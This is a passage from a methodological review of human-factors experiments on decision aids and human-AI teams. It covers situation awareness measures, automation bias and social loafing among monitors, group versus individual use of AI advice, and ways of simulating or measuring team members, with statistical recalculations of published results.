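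In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the simulation continues. In the full procedure, the operator first signals that she is ready for a question, and the time she takes to do so indicates her workload. The Turin researchers asked three questions per emergency and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

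The questions may also have helped them. One named two alarms and asked which needed checking first, so a confused operator could learn from it where to look. Participants with the AI answered different questions, such as what its suggestion was about, and got the first one as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth. The questions could therefore explain a difference in scores between the groups with and without AI. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report that situation awareness may decrease as operators become too dependent on the system's guidance. The concern is plausible, but testing it properly requires asking every group the same questions at the same times.

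Participants can also rate their own awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) combines ratings of how well they understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they had to give (S):

- SART score = U − (D − S)

Suppose an operator without an aid rates her understanding at 15, the task's demands at 12 and her available attention at 18. Her score is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. With an aid, she rates her understanding at only 9 and the demands at 6, while her attention stays at 18, so her score is still 21. This is a serious flaw for research on decision aids, because the score can hide a loss of understanding when an aid makes work feel easier. Roth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mica Endsley, who concluded that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their awareness better than they measure the awareness itself.

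Eye tracking shows where an operator looked and for how long. It would have identified the students in AutoCAMS who skipped a gauge, but not those who looked at a gauge and did not take in the reading.

### Why one measure is not enough

Roth and colleagues recommend combining measures of outcomes, measures of the process behind them, and participants' own assessments. Outcomes matter most in practice, but they don't explain much about why an operator did well or badly. One Turin participant hit the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The results would show this as a failure to control the plant, although the participant may have understood the fault. A good outcome can also mislead if the operator was working so hard that she could not have handled another problem.

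Comparing measures can also expose a mistaken interpretation. In *Lessons Learnt*, the Turin researchers write that participants without coloured alarms acknowledged more alarms than the others because they did not know which were critical. The simulator's records in *Managing the unexpected* show the opposite for groups 1 and 2. The group with coloured alarms acknowledged significantly more in two of the three emergencies. That paper first describes acknowledging many alarms as a sign of poor awareness and later treats a higher rate as better alarm management. The count is precise, but interpreting it requires other evidence about what the operator was thinking.

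Participants' opinions can also differ from their performance. In the first emergency, the group with coloured alarms rated the help they got in telling alarm priorities apart at 4.38 out of 5, while the group without them rated it at 2.81, but the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

The army report also advises testing with routine cases, harder cases where the aid should be most useful, and "edge cases" beyond its abilities, much as Morey and colleagues did with their nursing students. Edge cases show whether the operator recognises that the aid can't handle the situation and can take over. AFIRA would have looked like an almost complete success if the seventh fault had been left out.

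Roth and colleagues base their advice on published research and interviews, not on a test of whether evaluations that follow it reach better conclusions. Following the advice also raises the risk of a false positive with each added measure or scenario, as the 31 Turin tests illustrate. Researchers can limit this risk by naming one main outcome before they collect data and using the other measures to explain it.

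### Simplified and full-scope simulators

A microworld takes a few hours to learn, so students can become competent at it. A full-scope simulator reproduces a particular plant in detail, including its alarms, procedures and controls, and is normally used to train that plant's operators. When students use a full-scope simulator in a study, the equipment is realistic but the operators are not. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* describes a study in which 21 graduate students in nuclear subjects handled emergencies on a full-scope reactor simulator at the University of South China. The researchers considered the students suitable for developing a method, but not representative of licensed crews.

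The realism also made the eye-tracking data harder to interpret. Different procedures opened different display pages, so eye movements reflected screen layout as well as task complexity. AutoCAMS avoids this by presenting every fault on the same screen.

To find out whether microworld results apply to professionals, researchers need to vary the people and the simulator separately. They could give comparable faults to students and licensed operators, with half of each group in a microworld and half in a full-scope simulator. If they tested only students in the microworld and only licensed operators in the full-scope simulator, they could not tell whether the people or the simulator had caused a difference in results. Similar results would be ambiguous too, because the operators' greater skill might offset the greater difficulty of the full-scope simulator.

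Professionals' advantage over students may depend on the simulator. Licensed operators know their own plant's quirks and procedures, but this knowledge is of little use in an imaginary space capsule, so a microworld could make them look more like students than they are at work. This matters when an aid fails for the first time, because an experienced operator may recognise at once that a diagnosis doesn't fit her plant. The two AutoCAMS experiments show how trained people can miss such a mistake even while checking for it, but not how often a licensed operator would.

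## The same decision aid with one person and with a crew

Most cockpits and control rooms have more than one person on duty, partly so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers duplicate components for the same reason. If a sensor fails one time in ten, two independent sensors will fail together one time in a hundred. Two people are not independent in this way, because each knows the other is watching and may check less. Researchers have to give the same aid and task to individuals and to crews to find out whether a second person protects against the aid's mistakes. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, did this with students for NASA, after measuring how the aid affected people working alone.

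### One person, with and without the aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered their red zones. For half the students, an Automated Monitoring Aid announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

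| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows that the aid made students less vigilant, and *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated this kind of gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students were not pilots, and those with the aid did better overall. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an unannounced event than to mishandle an ordinary one.

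In discussing these results, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six imply 59%. Her other figures support 59%. Subtracting 83.03 from 88.67 leaves 5.64 correct responses on the twelve events where the aid failed. Students noticed 3.56 of the unannounced events (6 − 2.44) and resisted 2.08 of the wrong instructions (6 − 3.92), which also add up to 5.64. The 65% is probably the rate at which students followed wrong instructions (3.92 ÷ 6), copied into the wrong sentence.

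The unaided students had a near-perfect score on the six events but were right on only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. This may be because Skitka counted any response to the six events, even a wrong one, as noticing them. The six events may also have been easy to spot, in which case the aid's effect on less obvious events could be different.

Students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a high opinion of the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). People who off-load responsibility onto a machine might also do so with a colleague.

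### Adding a co-pilot

Skitka's crew experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone had the aid. In each pair, she randomly assigned one student to be the pilot, who flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, and the other to be the co-pilot. Both had to monitor the instruments. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

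She also varied two other things in the experiment. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others learned that they must. A third group learned that they must because people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

On average, the solo students and crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly affected either kind of error. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds.

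Training had no significant effect on omission errors either, but it did affect commission errors:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| May check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Must check the aid, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

This pattern is plausible, because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas an unannounced event gives no cue. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Skitka reports an F of 12.80 for training, where F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. With 32 observations per group, her means and standard deviations give an F of only about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). The variation between groups is itself about 12.6, so the paper may have printed that value instead of F. Accounting for the other factors in her analysis could have reduced the variation within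 groups, but probably not by the two-thirds needed to reach 12.80, since none of them had a significant effect. On the recalculated figures, the full explanation worked clearly better than permission to check, but not clearly better than a simple order to check.

### How much the null result rules out

Each pair had one set of buttons and so produced one omission score and one commission score. That is why 144 students yield 96 observations, 48 from individuals and 48 from pairs. The omission scores had a standard deviation of 1.81, so the uncertainty in the difference between individuals and pairs is:

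- standard error = 1.81 × √(1/48 + 1/48) = 0.37
- 95% margin = 1.96 × 0.37 ≈ 0.7 errors either way

Skitka does not give separate averages for individuals and pairs. Even if the two averages were identical, the data would be compatible with true averages of 2.2 misses for individuals and 1.5 for pairs, which would mean that a second person prevents about a third of the misses. The data would be equally compatible with pairs missing more by the same amount, and an airline would want to know about either difference.

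The experiment does count against the engineer's hope that a second person works like a second sensor. If one student misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two students watching independently would both miss only about 9.5%, or 0.57 of six. That improvement of 1.3 errors is well outside the margin, and an experiment of this size would have detected it more than nine times in ten. This calculation uses the overall average as each student's rate and assumes the events were about equally hard to catch, but the conclusion doesn't require a precise estimate. The second student may have helped a little but was not an independent safeguard.

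Detecting a small benefit from working in pairs requires many participants. Skitka would have needed about 206 individuals and 206 pairs, or 618 students, to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of half an error.

The reported distribution of omission errors also needs checking. According to the text, 51% of participants made at least one, but the chart's axis stops at 30%, too low to show the 49% who would have made none.

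### Pilots without a control, students with one

The student co-pilots had a different job from real co-pilots. Many had learned that they must check the aid, but they had no professional training as flight crew. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot. The multiplication problems also gave the co-pilots a reason to look away from the instruments. The null result may therefore be better evidence about students doing arithmetic than about the effect of a second pilot.

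A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested professional pilots in two-person crews. The crews still made automation errors, so having a colleague does not eliminate them. The study included no pilots flying alone, so the researchers could not tell whether crews made fewer errors than a single pilot would have.

The pilot data are more realistic, but only the students were tested both alone and in crews, so the studies together don't show how much a professional co-pilot adds. The students' result applies to pilots only if a professional co-pilot adds as little as a student does, which is the point in dispute. Comparing the pilots' crews with the solo students would mix the effect of a colleague with the effect of professional training. The missing experiment would test pilots in the same simulator both alone and in crews. Its solo condition would also be somewhat artificial, since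 airline pilots train to work in pairs.

### Watching less because someone else is watching

Skitka recorded a crew's errors but not how much each member monitored, so her results cannot show whether a co-pilot was distracted or the two people each relied on the other. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured monitoring directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, managed tasks from a simulated chemical plant, including an automated process that they could verify by clicking on two readings. There were 144 opportunities to do so in 48 minutes.

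Some participants had sole responsibility for the automated process. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation shared it and that only the pair's combined result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk. The automation never failed, so the outcome was the number of complete checks:

| | Complete checks, of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person with sole responsibility | 112 |
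| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| Both partners combined, counting each case once | 125 |

The drop from 112 to 85 (p = 0.03) is evidence of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task that others share. If both members of a pair had checked as diligently as the solo participants, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 cases. The pairs covered 125, so loafing seems to have eliminated about half of the possible gain from adding a second person.

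Cymek and colleagues go further and conclude that it cancelled the gain completely, because 125 checks is not significantly more than 112. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion. If they divided the participants equally, they had only nine pairs. Given the variation between individuals, the margin of error around the difference of 13 is at least 18 checks, so the data are compatible with both no gain and the full gain of 25.

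*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments that give stronger evidence of loafing and suggest a remedy. Partners who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person. Skitka's crews may have gained nothing because nobody could see which member had failed to look. If so, the number of people matters less than whether each is held accountable for a share of the checking.

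A colleague also brings information, which the silent partners in these experiments could not provide. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) concerns a single decision-maker who sees other people's opinions beside the AI's recommendation. That design can test the value of a second opinion without dividing responsibility for the decision.

### Counting people and counting teams

A pair that shares one set of buttons clearly counts as one observation. The unit of analysis, or what counts as one observation, is harder to choose when each team member produces a separate score, such as a trust rating or a number of checks. Teammates hear the same conversation and face the same difficulties, so their scores tend to be more alike than those of strangers. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if teammates' scores are no more alike than strangers' scores and 1 if teammates' scores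 are identical.

Suppose each score has a variance of σ². The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m. For m teammates, every pair of scores also shares some variation, which does not average out:

- variance of a team's average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of participants by it gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. With 30 teams of four and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 120 participants provide about as much information as 63 independent people.

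Counting all 120 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. If the aid has no effect, the test will then produce a significant difference about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed number of participants. With 120 people and r = 0.3:

| Teams | People per team | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
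|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1.3 | 92 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.9 | 63 |
| 12 | 10 | 3.7 | 32 |

Adding members to existing teams soon adds little information. At r = 0.3, a team of any size provides no more information than about 3.3 independent people. Researchers who want to study crews of ten cannot use pairs instead, and they should expect to need many crews.

Power, the chance of detecting a real effect, falls accordingly. With 60 independent people in each of two arms, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. With 15 teams of four in each arm, the difference has to be about 0.7 for the same chance of detection, so a modest improvement from a better display could easily go undetected.

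These figures apply when researchers assign whole teams to conditions and the teams are equal in size, which working teams seldom are. Researchers also rarely know r in advance. They can estimate it from a pilot study, but a handful of teams gives only a rough estimate, so planning for several values is safer.

### Groups that must agree on what to do with advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues compared individuals with groups whose members discussed the AI's advice. They recruited 326 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw eight facts about a criminal defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used.

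After practice cases with feedback, everyone faced six more cases. Ninety-three people judged them alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups that each had to reach a unanimous answer in a chatroom. Chiang and colleagues had planned groups of three, but 43 groups lost a member and continued as pairs.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Final answer matched COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
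| Final answer differed from COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct final answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Groups followed the program's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so discussion did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Groups and individuals were about equally accurate (p = 0.452), and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse for groups to 9 points better. The scores were similar largely because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases from which the researchers drew, so by following it more often, groups added nearly as many errors as they avoided. If a program were right 90% of the time and people followed its right and wrong advice at the same rates as in this study, groups would score about 72% and individuals about 61%. People would probably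 respond differently to a better program, but similar accuracy with a poor one does not mean that groups and individuals perform equally with any AI.

Chatroom conversations suggest how the program influenced groups. Some groups started with its prediction and argued for or against it. In others, members proposed following the program when they could not agree, a situation that individuals do not face. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups adopt the program's answer when their members hold weak, conflicting views, and reject it when someone disagrees strongly. This fits their finding that group members were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale, adjusted p = 0.047).

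Groups were also fairer than individuals on one of the three main fairness measures. Individuals were right about 48% of the time for Black defendants, 14 percentage points less often than for White defendants. For groups, the gap was under 2 points (p = 0.028). The other two measures showed no significant difference.

Parts of the design make it hard to attribute the extra agreement to group discussion alone. The chatroom always opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the program's prediction, so groups saw it twice and individuals once. Random assignment was also incomplete, because 22 of the 93 individuals had originally been assigned to the group condition but worked alone when no group formed within five minutes. The researchers could have avoided this by waiting until three people had gathered and only then randomly deciding whether those three would work together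 or separately. They also removed idle members from groups, which may have left the groups with more attentive people.

The experiment also has no groups without the program. In a pilot study, individuals who never saw its predictions agreed with them 42% of the time, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for groups. Skitka's crew experiment has the same gap, since all her pairs had the aid. Testing whether an aid affects groups differently from individuals requires four arms, with individuals and groups each tested with and without the aid. The effect of interest is then an interaction, and detecting it requires a much larger sample than either simple comparison.

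For the results in the table, Chiang and colleagues correctly treated each group's shared decision as one observation, so 326 people provided 185 observations. They also asked participants to divide the credit for correct decisions, and group members gave the program more credit than individuals did (t = 3.30). However, this test treated more than 1,100 ratings as independent. If ratings from the same person or group correlate at 0.3, t falls to about 2.2, which is borderline significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests.

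### Teams whose members answer alone first

The most recent direct comparison suggests the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave Italian master's students 19 logic puzzles and a chatbot with scripted answers. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, to build trust before the errors began. Everyone wrote down a private answer to each puzzle before seeing the chatbot's. Then 22 students finished alone with the chatbot, while others worked face to face in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before their discussion and others saw it afterward.

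Individuals who used the chatbot got 69% of the puzzles right. Teams got 79% if they saw its answer before talking and 75% if they talked first. Natali and colleagues also report that teams were less likely to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one.

The evidence is weak because there were few teams. The paper reports six, but its statistics imply seven: three that saw the chatbot first and four that talked first. The researchers treated each of a team's 19 answers as a separate observation, and they tested every arrangement against the chatbot's own score instead of testing teams against individuals. Combined, the teams got 102 of 133 answers right, compared with 289 of 418 for individuals. Even if every answer were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that because the real observations are the seven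 teams.

In the four teams that talked first, the chatbot seems to have removed about twice as many errors as discussion did, although Natali and colleagues describe discussion with peers as the most powerful boost to performance. Combining the members' private answers would have produced 38 errors in 76 puzzles. Discussion reduced these to 32, and consulting the chatbot reduced them to 19. The teams could also keep talking while they consulted the chatbot, so discussion may account for some of the second reduction.

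The disagreement with Chiang and colleagues may come from the tasks. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can often show the others why the answer is right, and then the chatbot's opinion hardly matters. Nobody can prove in a chatroom that a particular defendant will reoffend, so the group has no better argument than the program's prediction. The disagreement may also arise because the students answered privately before the discussion, while the Mechanical Turk groups saw the program's prediction before anyone had committed to an answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving groups both kinds of task and randomly assigning some groups to answer privately first, with enough groups to treat each one as a single observation.

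## Small laboratory teams with simulated or AI members

Experiments with whole crews need many participants, because each crew may count as only one observation. Recruiting one real participant per crew and having software play the other members is much cheaper. The participant still has a role, subordinates and several things to watch at once, and every participant works with identical colleagues. Researchers can also fill some places with an AI that does its share of the work, or with a hidden person who pretends to be an AI.

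### One commander and three simulated drone operators

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) put each participant in command of a simulated military operation to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three simulated operators use drones to search for missile sites, and a simulated strike team destroys the sites they find. The commander follows the operation on three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display, and can stop the convoy, change its route, move drones to other areas or call on a surveillance aircraft. If a drone takes more than 30 seconds to identify a threat, the commander can help.

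The decision aid uses an eye tracker in front of the main map. When something important happens, such as the loss of a drone, the aid checks where the commander is looking. If she has not noticed the change within three seconds, it displays a message, changes a colour or makes a box blink. If she is already looking at the right place, it does nothing. The aid follows fixed rules rather than using AI, and it alerts the commander without recommending an action.

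The 25 participants were students with an average age of 22, most with some military training. After passing a practice mission, each ran one mission with the aid and one without, in an order that varied between participants. Twice during each mission, the researchers called participants away to solve map problems and brought them back when the convoy reached a set point and needed a decision. Half of the score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on speed and 15% on reporting air strikes that came too late.

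Participants scored higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the benefit depended on the order of the missions. Those who started without the aid did much better once they had it (p < 0.001), while those who started with it scored about the same both times (p = 0.770). Jei and colleagues say the result shows the aid's potential for trained operators but may not apply to first-time users. They acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

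Practice alone could explain the difference between the two groups. Suppose that a beginner without the aid scores 50, that the aid adds 8 points for everyone, and that having already run one mission adds another 8:

| Order | First mission | Second mission | Apparent benefit of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid, then with it | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| With the aid, then without it | 58 | 58 | 0 |

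The aid seems to help only the first group, although it helps both equally. Averaging the two apparent benefits gives the correct benefit, 8, so the overall finding that the aid helped can still be right. The average would be misleading if people learned more or less from a first mission with the aid than from one without it. Comparing the groups on their first mission alone avoids this problem, but leaves only about 12 people in each group. Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment in which each person experiences only one condition.

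How the aid helped is also unclear. In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. The other three had, and the paper's quotations about the messages come from three participants. The median participant spent less time looking at the message area with the aid than without it (4.7 seconds versus 6.1, p = 0.073). Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues made reading more efficient or influenced people unconsciously, but the experiment tested neither idea. The aid also had no significant effect on how quickly participants made their first decision after an interruption.

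### Adding sound to the alerts

A commander looking at one screen will miss a blinking alert box on another, so Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, tested whether sound would help. Thirty-five students each ran one mission with visual alerts and one with the same alerts plus a beep and a spoken message. Both missions included the aid, so the experiment estimates only the effect of adding sound.

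The estimate was 8.8 points out of 100 (p = 0.049), with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 18. A commander could gain 8.8 points by saving another 18% of the convoy's health, or by moving up eight or nine places in the speed ranking of the 35 participants that this version of the score used. The total does not show whether convoy health or speed improved.

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers let a statistical procedure choose from many combinations of gaze measures, which tends to make p-values too small. Their final model also compares scores as if participants' gaze patterns had been the same with and without sound. But the sound is meant to change where people look. If it worked by improving how they scanned the screen, the model's estimate of the sound's effect would leave out some of that benefit.

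Sound had a clearer effect on attention. Participants noticed 64.3% of major events before the aid alerted them with sound, compared with 45.8% without sound (p = 0.003). Because they noticed these events before the alert played, earlier alerts had probably made them more watchful. Jei and colleagues suggest that the sound raised arousal, but they did not measure it. They also tracked gaze mainly on the central map, so a participant who learned of a lost drone from another screen could count as having missed it.

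Noticing more events did not make participants act sooner. The aid also intervened when a participant saw an event but did nothing, and it intervened equally often with and without sound (p = 0.94). Jei and colleagues propose that a future version of this alerting aid should recommend actions. Experimenters would then have to test whether commanders follow its bad recommendations.

### What scripted colleagues cannot do

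In the second paper, the same software played the operators in every session. The mission score therefore mainly shows how well one person managed predictable subordinates, although the paper sometimes calls it "team performance".

A human operator might object to an order to fly into an area where she has just seen a missile site. If she lost a drone, she would probably tell the commander within seconds, as the aid does. The experiments may therefore overstate how much the aid would add in a real command post. They could also understate it, because a commander who is talking with human colleagues may miss more of what is on the screen.

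Scripted colleagues also cannot share the blame for a mistake. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found that students checked an automated process less when they believed a partner was also checking it. The commander has no such partner, so the experiments cannot show whether she would watch the map less if a deputy were watching it too. They also cannot show how an error spreads, for example when the aid misleads one person, who then persuades another.

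Simulated colleagues work best for questions about one role. When researchers compare ten versions of an alert, for example, identical colleagues remove a lot of irrelevant variation. Researchers then need to test the best version with human operators, especially if it mainly passes on what those operators would have said.

### Replacing people with AI one at a time

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, varied how many members of a team were human, whereas scripted colleagues stay the same throughout an experiment. They used NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players manage a city's police, fire and hazardous-materials services. Each emergency requires particular vehicles or specialists, often from more than one player and sometimes in a set order. For example, a chemical spill requires the chemical truck at the right moment.

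The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, randomly assigned them to teams with no AI, one AI or two AIs, and also ran all-AI teams. Every team played five rounds of about five minutes. The AI had learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing all three roles over 200,000 iterations. It sent out its own vehicles but could not use the team's chat. It was therefore a teammate rather than a decision aid, and the experiment did not measure whether people relied on advice.

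The game calculates performance from how quickly a team completes each emergency:

- event score = (time taken ÷ time allowed) × difficulty
- team score = 100 × (worst possible total − actual total) ÷ (worst possible total − best possible total + 1)

Lower event scores are better. If an emergency of difficulty 3 has a limit of 60 seconds and the last vehicle it needs arrives after 20 seconds, the event score is 1. If the event scores add up to 24, and would have added up to 49 with no response and 0 with instant responses, the team score is 100 × 25 ÷ 50 = 50.

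After the last round, the human players answered questions about how well their team shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted. McNeese and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for perceived team cognition.

| Team | Number of teams | Human participants | Team score | Perceived team cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 10 | 30 | lowest | 74.8 |
| Two humans, one AI | 10 | 20 | about double the human teams' | 43.8 |
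| One human, two AIs | 10 | 10 | about the same as with one AI | 43.0 |
| Three AIs | 10 | 0 | highest | not measured |

The mixed teams scored about 17% lower than the AI-only teams. Their scores for perceived team cognition were about 42% lower than those of human teams. The paper's abstract states that they were 58% lower, but 58% is roughly the mixed teams' score as a percentage of the human teams' score.

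These results do not isolate the effect of having an AI as a teammate, because each AI had played the game many thousands of times and replaced an online volunteer who had just read the instructions. An expert human might have raised the score too. To separate the effect of expertise from that of being a machine, the researchers could have added teams in which a highly practised person took the AI's place and, like the AI, did not use the chat.

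It is also unclear why adding the first AI helped so much and adding the second hardly helped. In teams with one AI, it always managed hazardous materials. If that role was the hardest, replacing its human player would have removed the main cause of delay. McNeese and colleagues argue that the fixed roles did not matter because all three carried equal responsibility, but roles with equal responsibility can still differ in difficulty. Rotating the AI through the roles would have tested this. The team score also cannot show whether the humans in mixed teams played better than those in human teams, or whether the AI did well enough to make up for weaker human play.

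The low ratings of mixed teams partly reflect the questions, which included whether a teammate tried to express opinions and whether teammates listened well. An AI that cannot chat can hardly do well on either. McNeese and colleagues left chat out of their AI because they considered language software unreliable. Conversational AI has improved greatly since 2021, so the ratings are poor evidence about AI teammates that can chat.

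The analysis of these ratings shows another danger of comparing different kinds of team. Perceived team cognition explained 94% of the variation in team scores, and teams that rated their interaction highly tended to score worse. This pattern could arise even if better interaction helped within each kind of team, because human teams rated their interaction highly and scored badly, while teams with an expert, silent AI rated it low and scored well. To test whether better interaction helps, researchers would have to compare teams of the same kind.

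### A hidden person in place of the AI

McNeese and colleagues trained a real AI partly because earlier experiments had often used people pretending to be one. In these Wizard of Oz experiments, the hidden person, or "wizard", can handle unexpected questions that a script can't.

The method lets researchers study a kind of AI before anyone has built it. For example, they can test in a few weeks whether commanders would benefit from an assistant that explains why its advice might be wrong, and abandon the idea if nobody benefits. They can also plan the assistant's mistakes, as with a scripted aid, while keeping the rest of the conversation natural.

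A person playing the part of an AI, known as the wizard, imitates software poorly. Suppose a commander tells her AI drone operator to "have another look at that bridge". The wizard knows which bridge she means because he has followed the mission and understands what worries her. A real system might search the wrong bridge and report that it is clear. The commander would learn to give short, vague orders, and the researchers might conclude that such orders work well with AI. A wizard can also make the AI look worse than it is, because he types slowly, gets tired and can't search thousands of images in a second.

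Cohen and colleagues describe an "assumption gap" between what an AI must do for an experiment to make sense and what existing AI can do. Their example is face recognition at airport checkpoints, where a heat map could show security agents which parts of two faces the software had compared. In 2023 they reported that the heat maps then available made no demonstrable difference to performance in simulations. A wizard, a person simulating the AI, could draw much better ones. An experiment with the wizard's heat maps might show that good heat maps help, but it would give an airport no reason to buy the existing software.

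Researchers can make the wizard, the person secretly playing the AI, behave more like a real system by giving him only the information the AI would have, limiting him to a fixed set of replies, and copying the errors and delays of an actual system. Each restriction makes his replies more scripted, so the participant loses some of the natural conversation that justified using a person. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether they suspected a human, since people who do may be more forgiving or more polite. If a working system exists, the best check is to have some participants use it and see whether they behave like those who work with the wizard.

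### Measuring a team as a team

With at least two human members, researchers can study how team members interact, including who tells whom about a problem, how long the message takes and whether anyone asks for information that a colleague should have offered. A human commander can send messages to simulated operators, but the operators can't misunderstand them the way people do. In NeoCITIES, the player with two AI teammates had nobody to chat with.

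Coordination is also a property of the team. If an emergency needs a fire truck and a police car, both players may act promptly by their own standards, yet their vehicles may arrive too far apart to be useful. NeoCITIES measures the time between the first and last arrivals. The measure is precise, but McNeese and colleagues use it as part of a score for team situation awareness. The other part is called sequencing, although the formula they describe divides the number of correct vehicles by the total number sent and ignores their order.

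A team can score well on "awareness" just by sending the right vehicles at the same time. AI-only teams scored about as well as mixed ones, and nobody asked the human players what was happening in the city. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that the awareness measure is closely related to the team score, so it provides little independent evidence about why some teams did better.

A more direct method is to pause the simulation, as in SAGAT, and question each member separately. Suppose a bridge is closed. The fire and police players may both know this, or they may agree but wrongly believe it is open. If only the police player knows, the team may still manage if she warns her colleague before his truck reaches the bridge. Researchers therefore need to record whether answers are right, whether they agree and whether each person knows what her own role requires, because an average of correct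 answers would hide these differences.

Trust is similarly hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a person's trust in the team as a whole from emergent team trust, the pattern of trust among the members. Researchers usually measure trust in the team as a whole with a questionnaire, but some people may not count the AI as part of "the team", and telling them to include it may make them see it as more of a teammate. Repeating the questionnaire after every session could strengthen this effect. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of trust, because a person may carry out a group's decision out of politeness or deference even if she does not trust the group.

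Summing or averaging members' ratings to measure a team's trust can hide differences between members. If the members of one team rate their trust at 4, 4 and 4 out of 7, and the members of another at 6, 5 and 1, both teams total 12 and average 4. But in the second team, one person may be ignoring her colleagues or withholding information from them. Totals also rise with team size. Cohen and colleagues do not reject sums and averages, but they warn that researchers must show that the combined number measures something about the team.

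In the NeoCITIES ratings, three people contributed to each human team's score for perceived team cognition, but only one person did in teams with two AIs. The difference between 74.8 and 43.0 therefore compares the combined views of people who could discuss the game with the views of people who played without human teammates.

Measuring trust between particular members preserves more detail about who trusts whom. In a team of n members, each can rate n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) possible ratings, or two for a pair and 12 for a team of four. These ratings can show, for example, that everyone trusts the AI except the person who has to act on its advice. Researchers can then study how distrust spreads after the AI makes a mistake. However, an AI can't meaningfully fill in a questionnaire about its colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues say that researchers have hardly explored which behaviours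 are valid signs of team-level trust.

### One label for different kinds of team

The convoy and NeoCITIES experiments show how much teams can differ. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, apply a classification from psychology to 54 experiments on human-AI teaming published before April 2025. They sort the teams by features such as leadership, communication and how far members depend on one another. Applied to the two experiments here, the features look roughly like this:

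| Feature | Convoy mission | NeoCITIES |
|---|---|---|
| How members depend on one another | Commander works back and forth with each operator | Players contribute separately, sometimes in a set order |
| Roles | Only the participant can command | Any player could take any role |
| Leadership | One designated commander | No designated leader |
| Communication | Through the commander | Group chat for humans, none for the AI |
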